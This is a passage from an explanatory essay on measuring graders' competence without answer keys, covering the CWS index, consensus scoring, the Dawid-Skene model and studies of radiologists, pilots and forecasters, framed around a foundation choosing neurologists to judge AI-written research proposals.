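However, in arithmetic and putting it is hard to respond reliably to the wrong thing. A student who gives different answers to different sums, and repeats them a block later, is almost certainly responding to the size of the numbers, which determines the correct answer. A neurologist judging a proposal could be responding just as reliably to its prose style. The experiments show that the index can detect careful work when everyone is responding to the same thing, but they could not show how often experts respond to the wrong thing.

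In the arithmetic experiment, Weiss and colleagues also tested another measure that needs no correct answers: how closely each student's answers followed the pattern of addition or multiplication. When adding, for example, replacing 18 with 29 should raise the answer by the same amount whatever the other number is. Most students followed the right pattern, but how closely they followed it had almost no relation to their accuracy (0.05). A student who gives too much weight to the left-hand number in every problem can still produce a perfect additive pattern. Order within someone's answers is therefore not always informative, and each measure of it needs to be tested separately.

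Weiss and colleagues concede that the index also "did not fare particularly well" at showing which problems were harder in this experiment, although it had tracked difficulty well in the air traffic simulations.

The index's sensitivity to a single large error may also have affected these results. One of the least successful students had an index of 1.00 for adding a two-digit number to a three-digit one. The correct sums never exceed 1,075, but the average of this student's squared errors was about 7 million. One answer that was wrong by 20,000 or 30,000, perhaps because the student typed extra digits, would be enough to produce that figure. It would also explain the index, because an error that large adds equally to discrimination and inconsistency and outweighs everything else. The ratio is then 1 even if all the other answers are perfect.

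Wild answers also distort a group average. On the same problems, one of the best students had a root-mean-square error of about 4 but a root-mean-square distance of about 120 from the group's average. Consensus still ranked the students fairly well, because a distorted average affects everyone's distance from it, but a median would be safer. An analyst should look at the raw scores before dismissing anyone based on either measure.

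### Choosing people with an imperfect test

Correlations of 0.46 and 0.68 are respectable for measures calculated without the right answers, but choosing people by these measures can still often mean choosing the wrong person. The table converts each correlation into the chance that the measure ranks the more accurate of two randomly picked people higher. A coin toss would have a 50% chance. The conversion assumes that both the measure and accuracy roughly follow a bell curve, and the 95% intervals are approximate.

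| | Mental arithmetic (20 students) | Putting (12 golfers) |
|---|---|---|
| CWS index: correlation with accuracy | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| 95% interval | 0.01 to 0.76 | 0.15 to 0.90 |
| Chance of ranking two people correctly | 66% | 74% |
| Consensus: correlation with accuracy | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| 95% interval | 0.36 to 0.87 | 0.63 to 0.97 |
| Chance of ranking two people correctly | 75% | 85% |

The intervals are wide because the samples are small. For arithmetic, the true correlation could be close to zero or as high as three quarters. Consensus did better than the index both times, but their intervals overlap, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

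Suppose the foundation has 20 candidates and a test that works as well as the index did in the arithmetic experiment. If it keeps the ten people with the highest index, it can expect six or seven of them to be among the ten most accurate, compared with five if it chose at random. If it hires only the person with the highest index, that person will on average be about as good as the fourth best of the 20, but there is roughly a one in six chance that they will be worse than the average candidate.

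The test is therefore worth using if it is cheap and the foundation can hire several people, because the errors partly average out across a panel. It is a poor basis for trusting one neurologist's verdict over another's. It would also be hard to defend if a neurologist's career depended on the result, because it ranks a third of pairs wrongly.

The foundation might get worse results than these figures suggest. Weiss and colleagues point out that the size of such a correlation depends on how much the participants differ in skill, and they deliberately recruited students with a wide range of ability in arithmetic. Neurologists who have all passed the same examinations may be more alike in skill, which would weaken the correlation.

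### Pilots, geography students and memory

In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins (2009) asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to read about flights in various kinds of weather and rate the risk of each. The results at first went against the index, since the three groups' scores did not differ significantly and had no relationship with flight experience.

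Qualified pilots discriminated most between the scenarios, but geography students were the most consistent.

One explanation is that the participants remembered their earlier ratings. Someone who recalls giving a scenario a 7 can write 7 again without thinking about the weather, and the analyst will take this for consistent judgment.

A simple model shows how much damage this can do. Let r be the reliability that a grader would have if every repeat were a fresh judgment, measured by the intraclass correlation from the previous section. Suppose the grader remembers and repeats a share m of the first scores exactly, and judges the other items afresh. With two readings, we should then expect to observe about

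Apparent reliability = r + m × (1 − r)

A grader who assigns scores at random has an r of 0, so their apparent reliability is the share of scores they remember. If they remember 80%, it is 0.8, which corresponds to an index of 9. Memory also makes good and poor graders look more alike. If two graders have true reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 and each remembers half of the scores, their apparent reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.95, which halves the gap between them.

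Memory could therefore have hidden a real difference between the pilots and the students. But the first result has other possible explanations. The geography students may have used a simple rule that is easy to apply the same way twice, such as rating every scenario with low cloud as dangerous. They may also have used only a narrow part of the scale, which reduces both discrimination and inconsistency and can leave the ratio unchanged. Or the pilots may have been no more reliable than the students at rating these risks on paper.

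In a second study, Pauley and colleagues added a task meant to keep participants from relying on memory, and tested only qualified pilots. This time the index was related to flight experience. They concluded that the new procedure was a more valid measure of expertise than the old one.

Changing a procedure after a null result makes a later positive result weaker evidence. If there is no real relationship and each study has a 5% chance of finding one by luck, two studies have nearly a 10% chance of at least one success. The chance is higher if the researchers would have kept adjusting the procedure until something worked. But Pauley and colleagues had a sensible reason for this change, because memory is an obvious threat to any test that repeats items, and they would have had good grounds for blocking it from the start. They also collected new data instead of reanalyzing the old.

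More seriously, the second study did not test the memory explanation directly. It left out the geography students, so nobody knows whether they would still have been the most consistent group without relying on memory. The researchers also compared two separate studies, so another difference between the studies could have caused the change. A stronger design would randomly assign pilots and students to take the test with or without the blocking task. If memory explains the students' consistency, the blocking task should reduce it more than it reduces the pilots'.

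The conclusion also depends on treating flight experience as expertise. Pauley and colleagues judged the second procedure better because its results agreed with experience, but experience is one of the doubtful credentials that the index was supposed to improve on. Ratings of flights with known outcomes, or of risks that meteorologists could calculate, would have been an independent check.

Memory is a much smaller concern in the experiments with correct answers. The arithmetic students saw the 64 problems of each type in a new random order the second time, and few people could recall what they had guessed for 77 × 628 a block earlier. A golfer can't repeat a putt by remembering how far the ball rolled. Memory is a bigger problem for the foundation, because research proposals are long and distinctive. A neurologist who scored a proposal to treat Alzheimer's disease with a shingles vaccine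 will probably recognize it a month later, and may well remember whether it seemed good.

### Superforecasters

Few researchers have tested the index recently. Since 2015, there appears to have been no new study that compares the CWS ratio with correct answers, and only one that tests its two ingredients on people of known accuracy. (The 2017 paper by Herowati and colleagues doesn't test whether the index identifies accurate people.)

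In the one relevant study, Mellers and colleagues tested superforecasters, the top 2% of participants in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a research agency of the U.S. intelligence community. Thousands of people in these tournaments estimated the probability of political events. The researchers knew from the outcomes that the superforecasters were accurate, which avoids the circular reasoning of the studies that relied on job titles.

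Mellers and colleagues ran two surveys. The first had 173 superforecasters, 75 ordinary forecasters from the same tournaments and 92 undergraduates. The second had 67, 90 and 186 people from these groups, and some of the forecasters took part in both. Participants read statements such as one saying "it is likely" that China would seize a certain shoal. They wrote down the probability they thought the phrase conveyed and the lowest and highest plausible values.

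Superforecasters discriminated more. They put a larger distance between "almost impossible" and "almost certain" than either of the other groups did, in both surveys.

The results on consistency were mixed. Superforecasters were no better than the others at giving a phrase the same meaning whatever event it described. Another measure of consistency was the range between the lowest and highest plausible values for a phrase. Across all five phrases, superforecasters gave significantly narrower ranges in five of ten comparisons in the first survey and in all ten in the second. For "almost certain" in the second survey, the range averaged 20 percentage points for superforecasters, 32 for ordinary forecasters and 39 for undergraduates.

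A narrow range doesn't show that a person would give the same answer again. Someone can say that "likely" means 70% to 75% today and 55% to 60% next month. Participants never judged the same statement twice within a survey, so the researchers could not have computed the usual CWS index from these answers.

People who discriminated more also tended to be more consistent, giving narrower ranges, with correlations of 0.22 in the first survey and 0.39 in the second. Mellers and colleagues combined both measures with tests of logical and probabilistic reasoning into a single score, which correlated 0.46 and 0.60 with being a superforecaster. The reasoning tests contributed to these correlations, so consistency and discrimination alone cannot account for them. Superforecasters had also spent years putting numbers on uncertain events, which is similar to stating what "almost certain" means in percent,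 as the test required.

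## How can agreement among graders show which of them is competent?

Psychologists call rating people by their closeness to the group's average consensus scoring. In the arithmetic and putting experiments of 2009, it identified accurate people better than the CWS index did. To use it, the foundation would compare each neurologist's score for a proposal with the average of the other neurologists' scores, then average the gaps over all forty proposals. The neurologist with the smallest average gap would rank first.

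For the proposal that got 85, 60 and 30, the gaps between each score and the average of the other two are 40, 2.5 and 42.5. A small gap on one proposal says little about competence, since somebody has to be in the middle. But a neurologist who gave every proposal a 60 would rarely be far from the others, and could have a smaller average gap than a careful colleague who used the whole scale. Correlating each neurologist's scores with the others' average avoids rewarding this, because a constant score can't rise and fall with that average.

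Weiss and Shanteau object to consensus scoring altogether because, as noted earlier, people may agree on poor answers. Their 2004 chapter on the subject is called *The vice of consensus and the virtue of consistency*. In *Learning From Crowds*, Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) describe how a majority vote on a medical image favors the novices if there is only one true expert and several novices all mislabel the image in the same way.

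When graders share a mistake, their scores alone cannot reveal it. A simple consensus also counts a poor grader's opinion as much as a good one's, but statisticians can correct that by estimating every grader's accuracy at the same time. This requires only that the foundation's graders be right more often than wrong, even if they aren't experts.

### Three accuracies from three agreement rates

In the smallest case, three neurologists, X, Y and Z, sort proposals into promising and unpromising. Assume that half of the proposals are actually promising, and that each neurologist is as likely to misjudge a promising proposal as an unpromising one. Assume also that their errors are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether a proposal is promising, learning that one neurologist misjudged it doesn't change the probability that another did.

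The foundation doesn't know how accurate any of the graders is, but it can count how often each pair agrees. X and Y agree on 74% of the proposals, X and Z on 66%, and Y and Z on 62%.

Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong. If X is right with probability p and Y with probability q, then

Agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives an expression that splits into two factors, one for each person:

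2 × agreement − 1 = 4pq − 2p − 2q + 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Call 2p − 1 a grader's skill. It is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who tosses a coin, and −1 for someone who is always wrong. Writing x, y and z for the three skills, the agreement rates give three equations:

xy = 2 × 0.74 − 1 = 0.48

xz = 2 × 0.66 − 1 = 0.32

yz = 2 × 0.62 − 1 = 0.24

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only x:

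x² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So x is 0.8, which makes y 0.6 and z 0.4. Accuracy is (1 + skill) / 2, so X is right 90% of the time, Y 80% and Z 70%.

The foundation can use these figures to decide how far to trust each verdict. When all three neurologists agree, they are right 99% of the time. When X and Y outvote Z, they are right 94% of the time. But when Y and Z outvote X, they are right only 51% of the time, which is about as reliable as a coin toss, so the foundation could read the proposal again.

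Simple consensus scoring would have put the three in the right order. On average, X agrees with the other two on 70% of the proposals, Y on 68% and Z on 64%. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, proved that this holds generally for yes-or-no questions when errors are independent. In a group of N people, two members' average agreement with everyone else differs by

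Difference in agreement = difference in accuracy × (N − 2) / (N − 1) × (2m − 1)

where m is the average accuracy of the remaining people. If m is above 50%, the more accurate of the two agrees more with the group.

The last factor can also make the method useless in practice. Suppose one expert who is right 90% of the time works with nine people who are right 55% of the time. The expert will agree with the others on 54% of the items, while each of the nine will agree with the others on about 51% on average. The expert still comes first, but it would take hundreds of items to see the difference clearly.

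The calculation for X, Y and Z also requires the assumption that most of the graders beat chance. The equation x² = 0.64 has a second solution, −0.8, which makes y −0.6 and z −0.4. The three neurologists would then be right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. They would still agree exactly as often as before, so more data would not show which solution is correct. Knowing that one of them beats chance is enough, since the signs of the other two follow from it. The assumption seems safe for neurologists diagnosing a stroke, but less so for neurologists predicting which research will succeed.

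The solution is also sensitive to chance, which can easily move an agreement rate by seven or eight percentage points when there are forty proposals. If Y and Z had agreed on 55% of the proposals instead of 62%, the same arithmetic would have put X's accuracy at 112%.

### Two graders and two batches

If two neurologists agree on 74% of the proposals, we have only one equation, xy = 0.48, for two unknowns. They could be right 90% and 80% of the time, or 100% and 74%, or about 85% each.

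Real cases have more unknowns, since good proposals are rarely exactly half of the batch and most graders are better at recognizing one category than the other. Each grader then has an unknown sensitivity and an unknown specificity, and the share of good proposals is also unknown. Walter and Irwig compare the number of unknowns with the information in the data. With two graders, there are five unknowns. Their verdicts can combine in four ways, but only three of the four frequencies are independent because they add up to 100%. With three graders, there are seven unknowns and seven independent frequencies, which is just enough. With four, there are nine unknowns and fifteen independent frequencies, so the analyst can use the extra six to test whether the model fits.

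Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate error rates with only two graders, which in their case were medical tests. Both tests are applied to two populations with different shares of positives. Each population gives three independent frequencies, six in total. If each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations, there are also six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two shares of positives.

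Their example compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, in two populations: 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 people from a Missouri sanatorium study. Nearly everyone in the school district was healthy, so when the tests disagreed there, one of them had usually given a false positive. Nine people tested positive only on the Tine test and four only on the Mantoux, which suggests false-positive rates of a little under 2% for the Tine and a little under 1% for the Mantoux. In the sanatorium study most people were infected, so most disagreements arose because one test had missed a case.

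Solving the equations gave false-positive rates of 0.7% for the Mantoux test and 1.6% for the Tine test, and false-negative rates of 3.4% and 3.1%. The estimated share of infected people was 2.7% in the school district and 72% in the sanatorium study.

Hui and Walter could check part of this. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture, the Mantoux test missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%, which is well within the margin of error. This is encouraging, but the patients came from the same sanatorium study, so they probably overlap with the data behind the estimates, and the check covers only missed cases, not false alarms.

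These equations also have a second solution, in which the healthy and infected groups are swapped and both tests are nearly always wrong. Hui and Walter exclude it by assuming that the established test is better than chance.

The foundation could use this method with only two neurologists if it had proposals from a strong AI system and a weak one. But each neurologist's error rates would need to be the same on both batches. If the weak system's bad proposals were easier to spot than the strong system's, specificity would be higher on the weak system's batch, and the estimates would be wrong.

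### The Dawid-Skene model

The general method is slightly older. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, addressed patient records, where several doctors may question the same patient and write down different answers. Their model allows any number of graders and categories. Walter and Irwig mention one of its first uses, in which five anesthetists rated the same patients' fitness for surgery.

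This is a latent-class model, so each item's true category is hidden. A share π(k) of all items belongs to category k. Each grader j has an error matrix whose entry θⱼ(k, l) is the probability that the grader chooses category l for an item whose true category is k, so each row adds up to 1. With two categories, the matrix contains only the grader's sensitivity and specificity and their complements. With three, such as fund, revise and reject, it can also show that a grader often confuses "revise" with "fund" but never "reject" with "fund". The model assumes that graders' choices are independent of one another given the item's true category.

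Dawid and Skene used the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm to estimate the error matrices and the true categories together, since both are unknown. The algorithm starts with a guess, then alternates between working out each error matrix by counting, using the current estimates of the categories, and working out the probable category of each item from the error matrices.

Raykar and colleagues use the graders' votes for the initial guess. If two of three graders call a proposal promising, the starting probability that it is promising is two thirds. Tᵢ(k) is the current probability that item i belongs to category k.

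The maximization step treats these probabilities as fractional counts and calculates the error matrices and category shares from them:

θⱼ(k, l) = (sum of Tᵢ(k) over the items that grader j put in category l) / (sum of Tᵢ(k) over all items that grader j judged)

π(k) = (sum of Tᵢ(k) over all items) / (number of items)

The expectation step then uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities for each item. If the graders gave item i the verdicts a, b, c and so on, the new probability is

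Tᵢ(k) = π(k) × θ₁(k, a) × θ₂(k, b) × θ₃(k, c) × … / (the same product, added up over all categories)

Conditional independence allows us to multiply the graders' probabilities together. If a grader skipped an item, we leave that grader out of the product.

The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. No round can make the observed verdicts less probable under the model, which is why Dawid and Skene call the algorithm a "slow but sure" way to find the best-fitting estimates. The algorithm can stop at a solution that is better than nearby solutions but not the best overall, so Raykar and colleagues suggest running it from several starting points.

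An example from Walter and Irwig's review shows how the steps fit together. Three experienced radiologists independently read the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, and recorded whether the lining of the lungs had thickened. Walter and Irwig estimated that 5.4% of the men had thickening, and that the radiologists had sensitivities of 76.5%, 64.4% and 74.9% and specificities of 98.9%, 96.5% and 99.0%. Putting these estimates into the expectation step gives the probabilities in the table.

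| Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Number of men | Probability of thickening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 34 | Over 99.9% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 19 | 99% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 12 | 95% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 11 | 95% |
| Yes | No | No | 23 | 27% |
| No | No | Yes | 21 | 27% |
| No | Yes | No | 59 | 6% |
| No | No | No | 1,513 | 0.1% |

A lone "yes" from reader 2 is much weaker evidence than one from reader 1 or reader 3, because reader 2 gives about three times as many false alarms.

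For the maximization step, we multiply the number of men in each row by their probability of having thickening. The products add up to about 92 men with thickening. The rows where reader 1 said yes account for about 70.4 of them, so reader 1's sensitivity is 70.4 / 92, or 76.5%. That is the figure we started with, which means the algorithm has converged.

A majority vote would have found thickening in only 76 men. Measured against that vote, the readers' sensitivities are 86%, 75% and 84%. These figures are probably too high, partly because each reader's own vote counts toward the majority and partly because the majority misses cases that only one reader noticed.

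However, the estimates are imprecise even with 1,692 X-rays. Only about 92 of the men had thickening, so the standard errors of the sensitivities are between 11 and 17 percentage points. Reader 1's sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 98%. If the foundation applied the model to three neurologists and forty proposals, it would learn very little about any one neurologist.

Walter and Irwig also caution that reader 2 may be less accurate or may be using different criteria for what counts as thickening. The same data could also arise if readers 1 and 3 tended to make the same errors. Because the model has seven unknowns and is fitted to seven frequencies, it reproduces the data almost perfectly whichever explanation is true.

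### Biased graders and random ones

Counting every vote equally can produce the wrong verdict even when the model's estimates would support the right one. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example with two categories, which we can call promising and unpromising. Only 20% of the items are promising. The first two graders say promising, and the third says unpromising. The first grader recognizes 75% of promising items and 60% of unpromising ones, the second 65% and 70%, and the third 90% and 80%. The two products in the expectation step are then

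Promising: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

Unpromising: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The probability that the item is promising is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, although two of the three graders voted for it. The probability is low partly because promising items are rare. But even if half of the items were promising, it would be only 34%, because the third grader is so much better than the other two.

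The error matrix also separates kinds of grader that a single accuracy figure would not distinguish. The table shows four invented neurologists and how much each one's verdict changes the odds that a proposal is promising. The last column is a score from *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2012).

| Neurologist | Approves good proposals | Approves bad proposals | Effect of approval on the odds | Effect of rejection on the odds | Score |
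|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 90% | 10% | Multiplies by 9 | Divides by 9 | 0.64 |
| Generous | 98% | 40% | Multiplies by 2.5 | Divides by 30 | 0.34 |
| Random | 90% | 90% | None | None | 0 |
| Reversed | 10% | 90% | Divides by 9 | Multiplies by 9 | 0.64 |

The generous neurologist approves many bad proposals, so their approval is weak evidence that a proposal is good. But they hardly ever reject a good proposal, so their rejection is stronger evidence that a proposal is bad than a rejection from the accurate neurologist. A foundation that dismissed the generous neurologist for being too lenient would lose that information, whereas the model keeps it and corrects for the leniency.

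The random neurologist approves nine proposals out of ten regardless of quality, so these votes carry no information about which proposals are good. If 90% of a batch happened to be good, the random neurologist would be right 82% of the time and would agree with colleagues on most proposals. Consensus scoring might therefore give this person a high score. In the Dawid-Skene model, however, the vote has no effect because the probabilities of approving a good proposal and a bad one are equal and cancel.

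Raykar and Yu's score is

Score = (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

In the symmetric case of X, Y and Z, sensitivity + specificity − 1 equals the skill 2p − 1, so the score is the skill squared. The score does not depend on how many items are positive. Raykar and Yu use it to find people who label items at random, whom they call spammers, on websites that pay strangers small sums for each label. Their algorithm removes the spammers, re-estimates the answers from everyone else's labels, and repeats. In their tests on simulated and real data, it was at least as accurate as earlier methods and relied on far fewer people.

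Squaring gives the reversed neurologist the same score as the accurate one. That is reasonable if the analyst can identify the reversed neurologist, since flipping all of that neurologist's verdicts would make the two equally useful. But the model can identify reversed graders only by comparing them with the rest of the panel. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that if too many graders give reversed answers, the model "cannot separate the truth from the lies". They found no sign of such graders in their own data.

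### Difficult items and shared beliefs

The Dawid-Skene model assumes that each grader has the same error rates on every item in a category, which is rarely true. Raykar and colleagues point out that almost all radiologists recognize an advanced cancer. Agreement on such cases makes every grader look skilled. Suppose everybody gets half of the items right because they are easy, and guesses on the other half because they are hard. Each grader is then right 75% of the time, and any two agree on 75% of the items, but the equations for three graders would put their accuracy at 85%.

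Raykar and Yu mention extensions by Carpenter and by Whitehill and colleagues that estimate each item's difficulty, so that agreement on easy items adds little to anyone's estimated skill. Estimating at least one more unknown per item requires more verdicts on each item.

Anthropologists arrived at similar mathematics from a different problem. Someone who asks villagers which illnesses are contagious may want to know what the village believes, and which villagers know its beliefs best. In 1986, Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder published cultural consensus theory, which estimates both from the pattern of agreement. In its basic form, each person either knows the answer to a question or guesses among the L possible answers. If two people know shares c and d of the answers, then

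cd = (L × agreement − 1) / (L − 1)

For yes-or-no questions L is 2, and this becomes the equation for X, Y and Z. X's skill of 0.8 is what we would expect from someone who knows 80% of the answers and guesses the rest, getting half of those guesses right.

In this theory, the "correct" answers are the ones the group shares, whether or not they are true. That suits an anthropologist studying what a group believes, but the foundation wants to know which proposals have merit. The equations are the same in both cases, so a good fit cannot show that the neurologists' shared standard is right. If the panel contains two schools of thought with different standards, a model with a single answer key doesn't accurately describe their beliefs either.

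### Tests against known answers

Researchers have tested these methods on tasks where they knew the answers but kept them out of the calculation. In *Inferring Expertise in Knowledge and Prediction Ranking Tasks*, Lee, Steyvers and colleagues (2012) gave 70 students eight ordering tasks. Six had ten items each, such as American holidays by date or countries by area. In the other two, students predicted the final order of the 32 National Football League teams in the 2010 season and the order in which 20 contestants would leave the television show *Survivor*. The students also rated their own knowledge before each task and their confidence after it.

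The model assumes that every item has a position on a scale that all the students share, and that each student perceives the positions with some random error. A student with small errors produces an order close to the shared one. The model estimates the positions and the size of each student's errors together, using only the students' rankings.

On the six knowledge tasks, the model's estimate of the size of a student's errors correlated with the actual inaccuracy of the student's ranking at 0.95 for presidents, 0.92 for both holidays and countries, 0.81 for constitutional amendments, 0.78 for American cities and 0.56 for world cities. The correlation was 0.72 for football and 0.40 for *Survivor*. Students' ratings of their own knowledge were much less informative, with correlations of 0.31 at best. Their confidence after the task was somewhat more informative, with a correlation as high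 as 0.61 for presidents, but never as informative as the model's estimate.

The weaker result for world cities has no obvious explanation. The students found that task hard, but they also found it hard to order countries by area, where the model did very well. Lee and colleagues say that their method would probably fail if most people shared the same false belief, which may have happened with the cities. They also note that the model only ranks people, so it can identify the best student in a group but can't show how good that student is.

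Kurvers and colleagues tested the simpler method, which measures only how often each person agrees with the others, on four existing sets of yes-or-no judgments. They knew the correct answers from medical follow-up, tissue samples, later events or population figures.

| Task | People | Cases | Correlation of agreement with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer on mammograms | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
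| Skin cancer on magnified images | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
| Political forecasts | 90 forecasters | 94 | 0.84 |
| Which of two cities is larger | 99 people | 1,000 | 0.84 |

By the conversion used earlier for the CWS index, a correlation of 0.56 means ranking two people correctly about 70% of the time, and 0.84 means about 82%. These results are better than the index's and come from much larger samples, two of which consisted of practicing doctors.

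The mammogram result may be lower because only 17% of the women had cancer. Agreement then depends mostly on how radiologists judge healthy women, so a radiologist who missed many cancers could still agree with colleagues on most cases. But Kurvers and colleagues gave sensitivity and specificity equal weight when they measured accuracy. The Dawid-Skene model estimates sensitivity and specificity separately, so it might have done better on these data.

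Kurvers and colleagues also chose people by how much they agreed with others on one set of cases, then measured their accuracy on another. Between 20 and 30 cases were enough to find people who were clearly better than average. The method worked even when they chose from groups of only three people. It is therefore practical for the foundation, whose neurologists will all read forty proposals anyway.

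But people who usually agreed with the others were more accurate only on cases that the majority got right. So a foundation cannot use agreement to find someone who can spot a brilliant proposal that everyone else rejects.

The advantage of weighting graders unequally depends on how much they differ. Raykar and colleagues used 2,115 suspicious regions on mammograms for which biopsies had shown whether cancer was present. They simulated two expert radiologists and three novices, and measured how well the combined verdicts separated cancers from harmless regions, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Majority voting scored 0.962, and their EM method, which weights graders unequally, scored 0.991. With one expert and seven novices, majority voting fell to 0.872 and the EM method only to 0.967.

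Those simulated radiologists made independent errors, as the model assumes, and the method used measurements from the images as well as the votes. With four real radiologists and 75 breast lesions, the difference almost disappeared, at 0.944 for the EM method and 0.937 for majority voting. If its neurologists are about equally good, the foundation loses little by counting their votes equally.

Agreement can also serve as an entrance test for a new grader, human or machine. In *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing of Automated Neonatal Seizure Detection*, Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues (2025) compared several such tests for software that looks for seizures in recordings of newborns' brain activity. The most successful test replaces each panel member in turn with the candidate, who passes if the panel's average agreement does not fall by more than sampling variation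 would explain. The test measures agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but allows more than two graders.

Kljajic and colleagues simulated graders so that they would know which ones were experts. They created 116 panels of 30, with between 1 and 29 experts in each. In half of the panels, the non-experts marked too many seizures or too few, and in the rest their errors had no consistent direction. On average, with more weight given to panels with many experts, the replacement test classified between 96% and 99% of graders correctly. Passing everybody would have classified 66% correctly. A more lenient test, which a candidate passed by doing as well as any one member of the panel, also classified 66% correctly, so it was no better than passing everybody.

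The choice of test matters for real software too. An earlier study, using another criterion, found a published seizure detector to be no worse than human experts, but the detector failed when Kljajic and colleagues applied the replacement test to it.

In the simulations, experts passed the replacement test whatever the panel's makeup. Non-experts also often passed when there were few experts, but the test rejected more of them as the number of experts grew. The non-experts who marked too many seizures shared a bias, which raised their agreement with one another. A foundation that recruits neurologists by how well they agree with its current ones is therefore unlikely to turn away a good candidate, but it will keep out poor ones only if most of its current neurologists are good.

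## Can a grader be consistent and discriminating yet wrong?

A grader can have a high CWS index and still be wrong, because the index depends on how widely the scores vary and how well they repeat, not on which items get the high ones. Grader A scored each of four AI-written answers about Alzheimer's trials twice and had an index of about 41. Suppose A's scores were right, with answer 1 the worst and answer 4 the best. Graders D and E gave the same four pairs of scores as A, but to different answers, so they had the same index even though their scores were wrong.

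| | Length in words | Grader A | Grader D | Grader E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 450 | 2, 3 | 9, 9 | 4, 5 |
| Answer 2 | 900 | 4, 5 | 7, 6 | 9, 9 |
| Answer 3 | 250 | 7, 6 | 4, 5 | 2, 3 |
| Answer 4 | 650 | 9, 9 | 2, 3 | 7, 6 |
| CWS index | | 41.2 | 41.2 | 41.2 |
| Correlation with A's average scores | | 1 | −0.99 | 0.00 |

D puts the answers in reverse order. E ignores the content and gives one point per hundred words, rounding halves up on one reading and down on the other. All three have the same index because the ratio's numerator and denominator are both sums over the items, and reordering the terms of a sum doesn't change it. Four answers have 24 possible orders, so 23 wrong orders can produce the same index of 41 as the right one. For forty proposals, the number of possible orders has 48 digits.

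A grader who thought 1 was the top mark could produce D's scores, and a single obviously bad answer would reveal the mistake. E's habit is harder to catch because longer and more polished answers are often better, and because E's colleagues may share it.

Most graders probably respond partly to merit and partly to something else. Suppose polish and merit are unrelated in a batch of proposals. In one neurologist's scores, merit accounts for a variance of 4, polish for none, and random error for 4. In another's, merit accounts for 1, polish for 8, and error for 1. With two readings, the expected index is 1 + 2 × 4/4 = 3 for the first neurologist and 1 + 2 × 9/1 = 19 for the second. But the first neurologist's scores correlate 0.71 with merit (the square root of 4/8), and the second's only 0.32 (the square root of 1/10). If the foundation chose by the index, it would hire the second neurologist,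 whose scores track merit less closely.

In general, a score's correlation with merit can't be larger than the square root of its reliability. Grader A's reliability of 0.95 allows any correlation between −0.98 and 0.98, while a reliability of 0.25 allows only correlations between −0.5 and 0.5.

Repeated errors can raise a reliability coefficient. Zhu calculated a KR-20 of 0.522 for the AI judge that misjudged 4.72% of checklist points, almost the same as the 0.523 for the correct verdicts on the same answers. When Zhu instead added random errors to the correct verdicts at the judge's own error rates, the coefficient averaged only 0.470. The judge's real errors clustered in particular questions and answers, so they looked like differences between the answers. The close match between 0.522 and 0.523 was partly a coincidence, since the data came from only 13 questions.

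### Choosing what to measure

Weiss and colleagues concede that the index "can be fooled" if a supposed expert consistently discriminates an irrelevant feature, a concern they trace to Weiss and Shanteau's 2003 paper. They reply that the analyst must compute the index from a response that "captures the heart of performance on the task", and that finding this response requires knowledge of the field.

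This is good advice for air traffic control, where an analyst can choose among many things to measure, such as the time a plane spends in a sector. It helps the foundation less, because graders A, D and E all gave the same appropriate kind of response, a score from 0 to 10. They differed in which property of the answer determined the score, and the analyst can't correct that by measuring a different response.

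The index in the putting experiment had the same problem, because it didn't account for which targets were farther away. A golfer who consistently hit the ball 1.5 meters when the target was nearest and 1.2 meters when it was farthest would have had about the same index as one who did the opposite. No experienced golfer putts like that, because golfers see where each ball stops and correct themselves, which neurologists who review proposals can rarely do.

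Weiss and colleagues also point out that their participants knew nothing about the index and were trying to be accurate. That is a fair defense of the index against deliberate gaming, but it doesn't help when a grader who is trying to be accurate has the wrong idea of what makes a proposal good.

Larrick and Feiler give the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently about the stars and human behavior, although the predictions have nothing to do with reality. Suppose this astrologer rated twenty people's leadership talent from their birth charts, then rated them again a month later. The index would be high, because the ratings would differ from person to person as the charts do, and applying the rules of astrology to the same chart would produce much the same rating both times.

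We can dismiss the astrologer only because we know, from outside the ratings, that birth charts don't predict leadership. Weiss and colleagues say that experts in the field supply the knowledge an analyst needs, but in this field the recognized experts are astrologers, who would say that the chart is the right basis for a rating. Astrology is an easy case because most readers have made up their minds about it. A neurologist may believe just as firmly that proposals with brain imaging are sounder, and the foundation may have no evidence either way.

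The analyst doesn't need a complete answer key, because one can know that word count is irrelevant without knowing which proposal would work. If the foundation cut all four answers to 250 words, the length of the shortest, E would give each the same average score, and E's index would fall to 0. But this method only removes features that somebody has thought of.

### AI judges that repeat their mistakes

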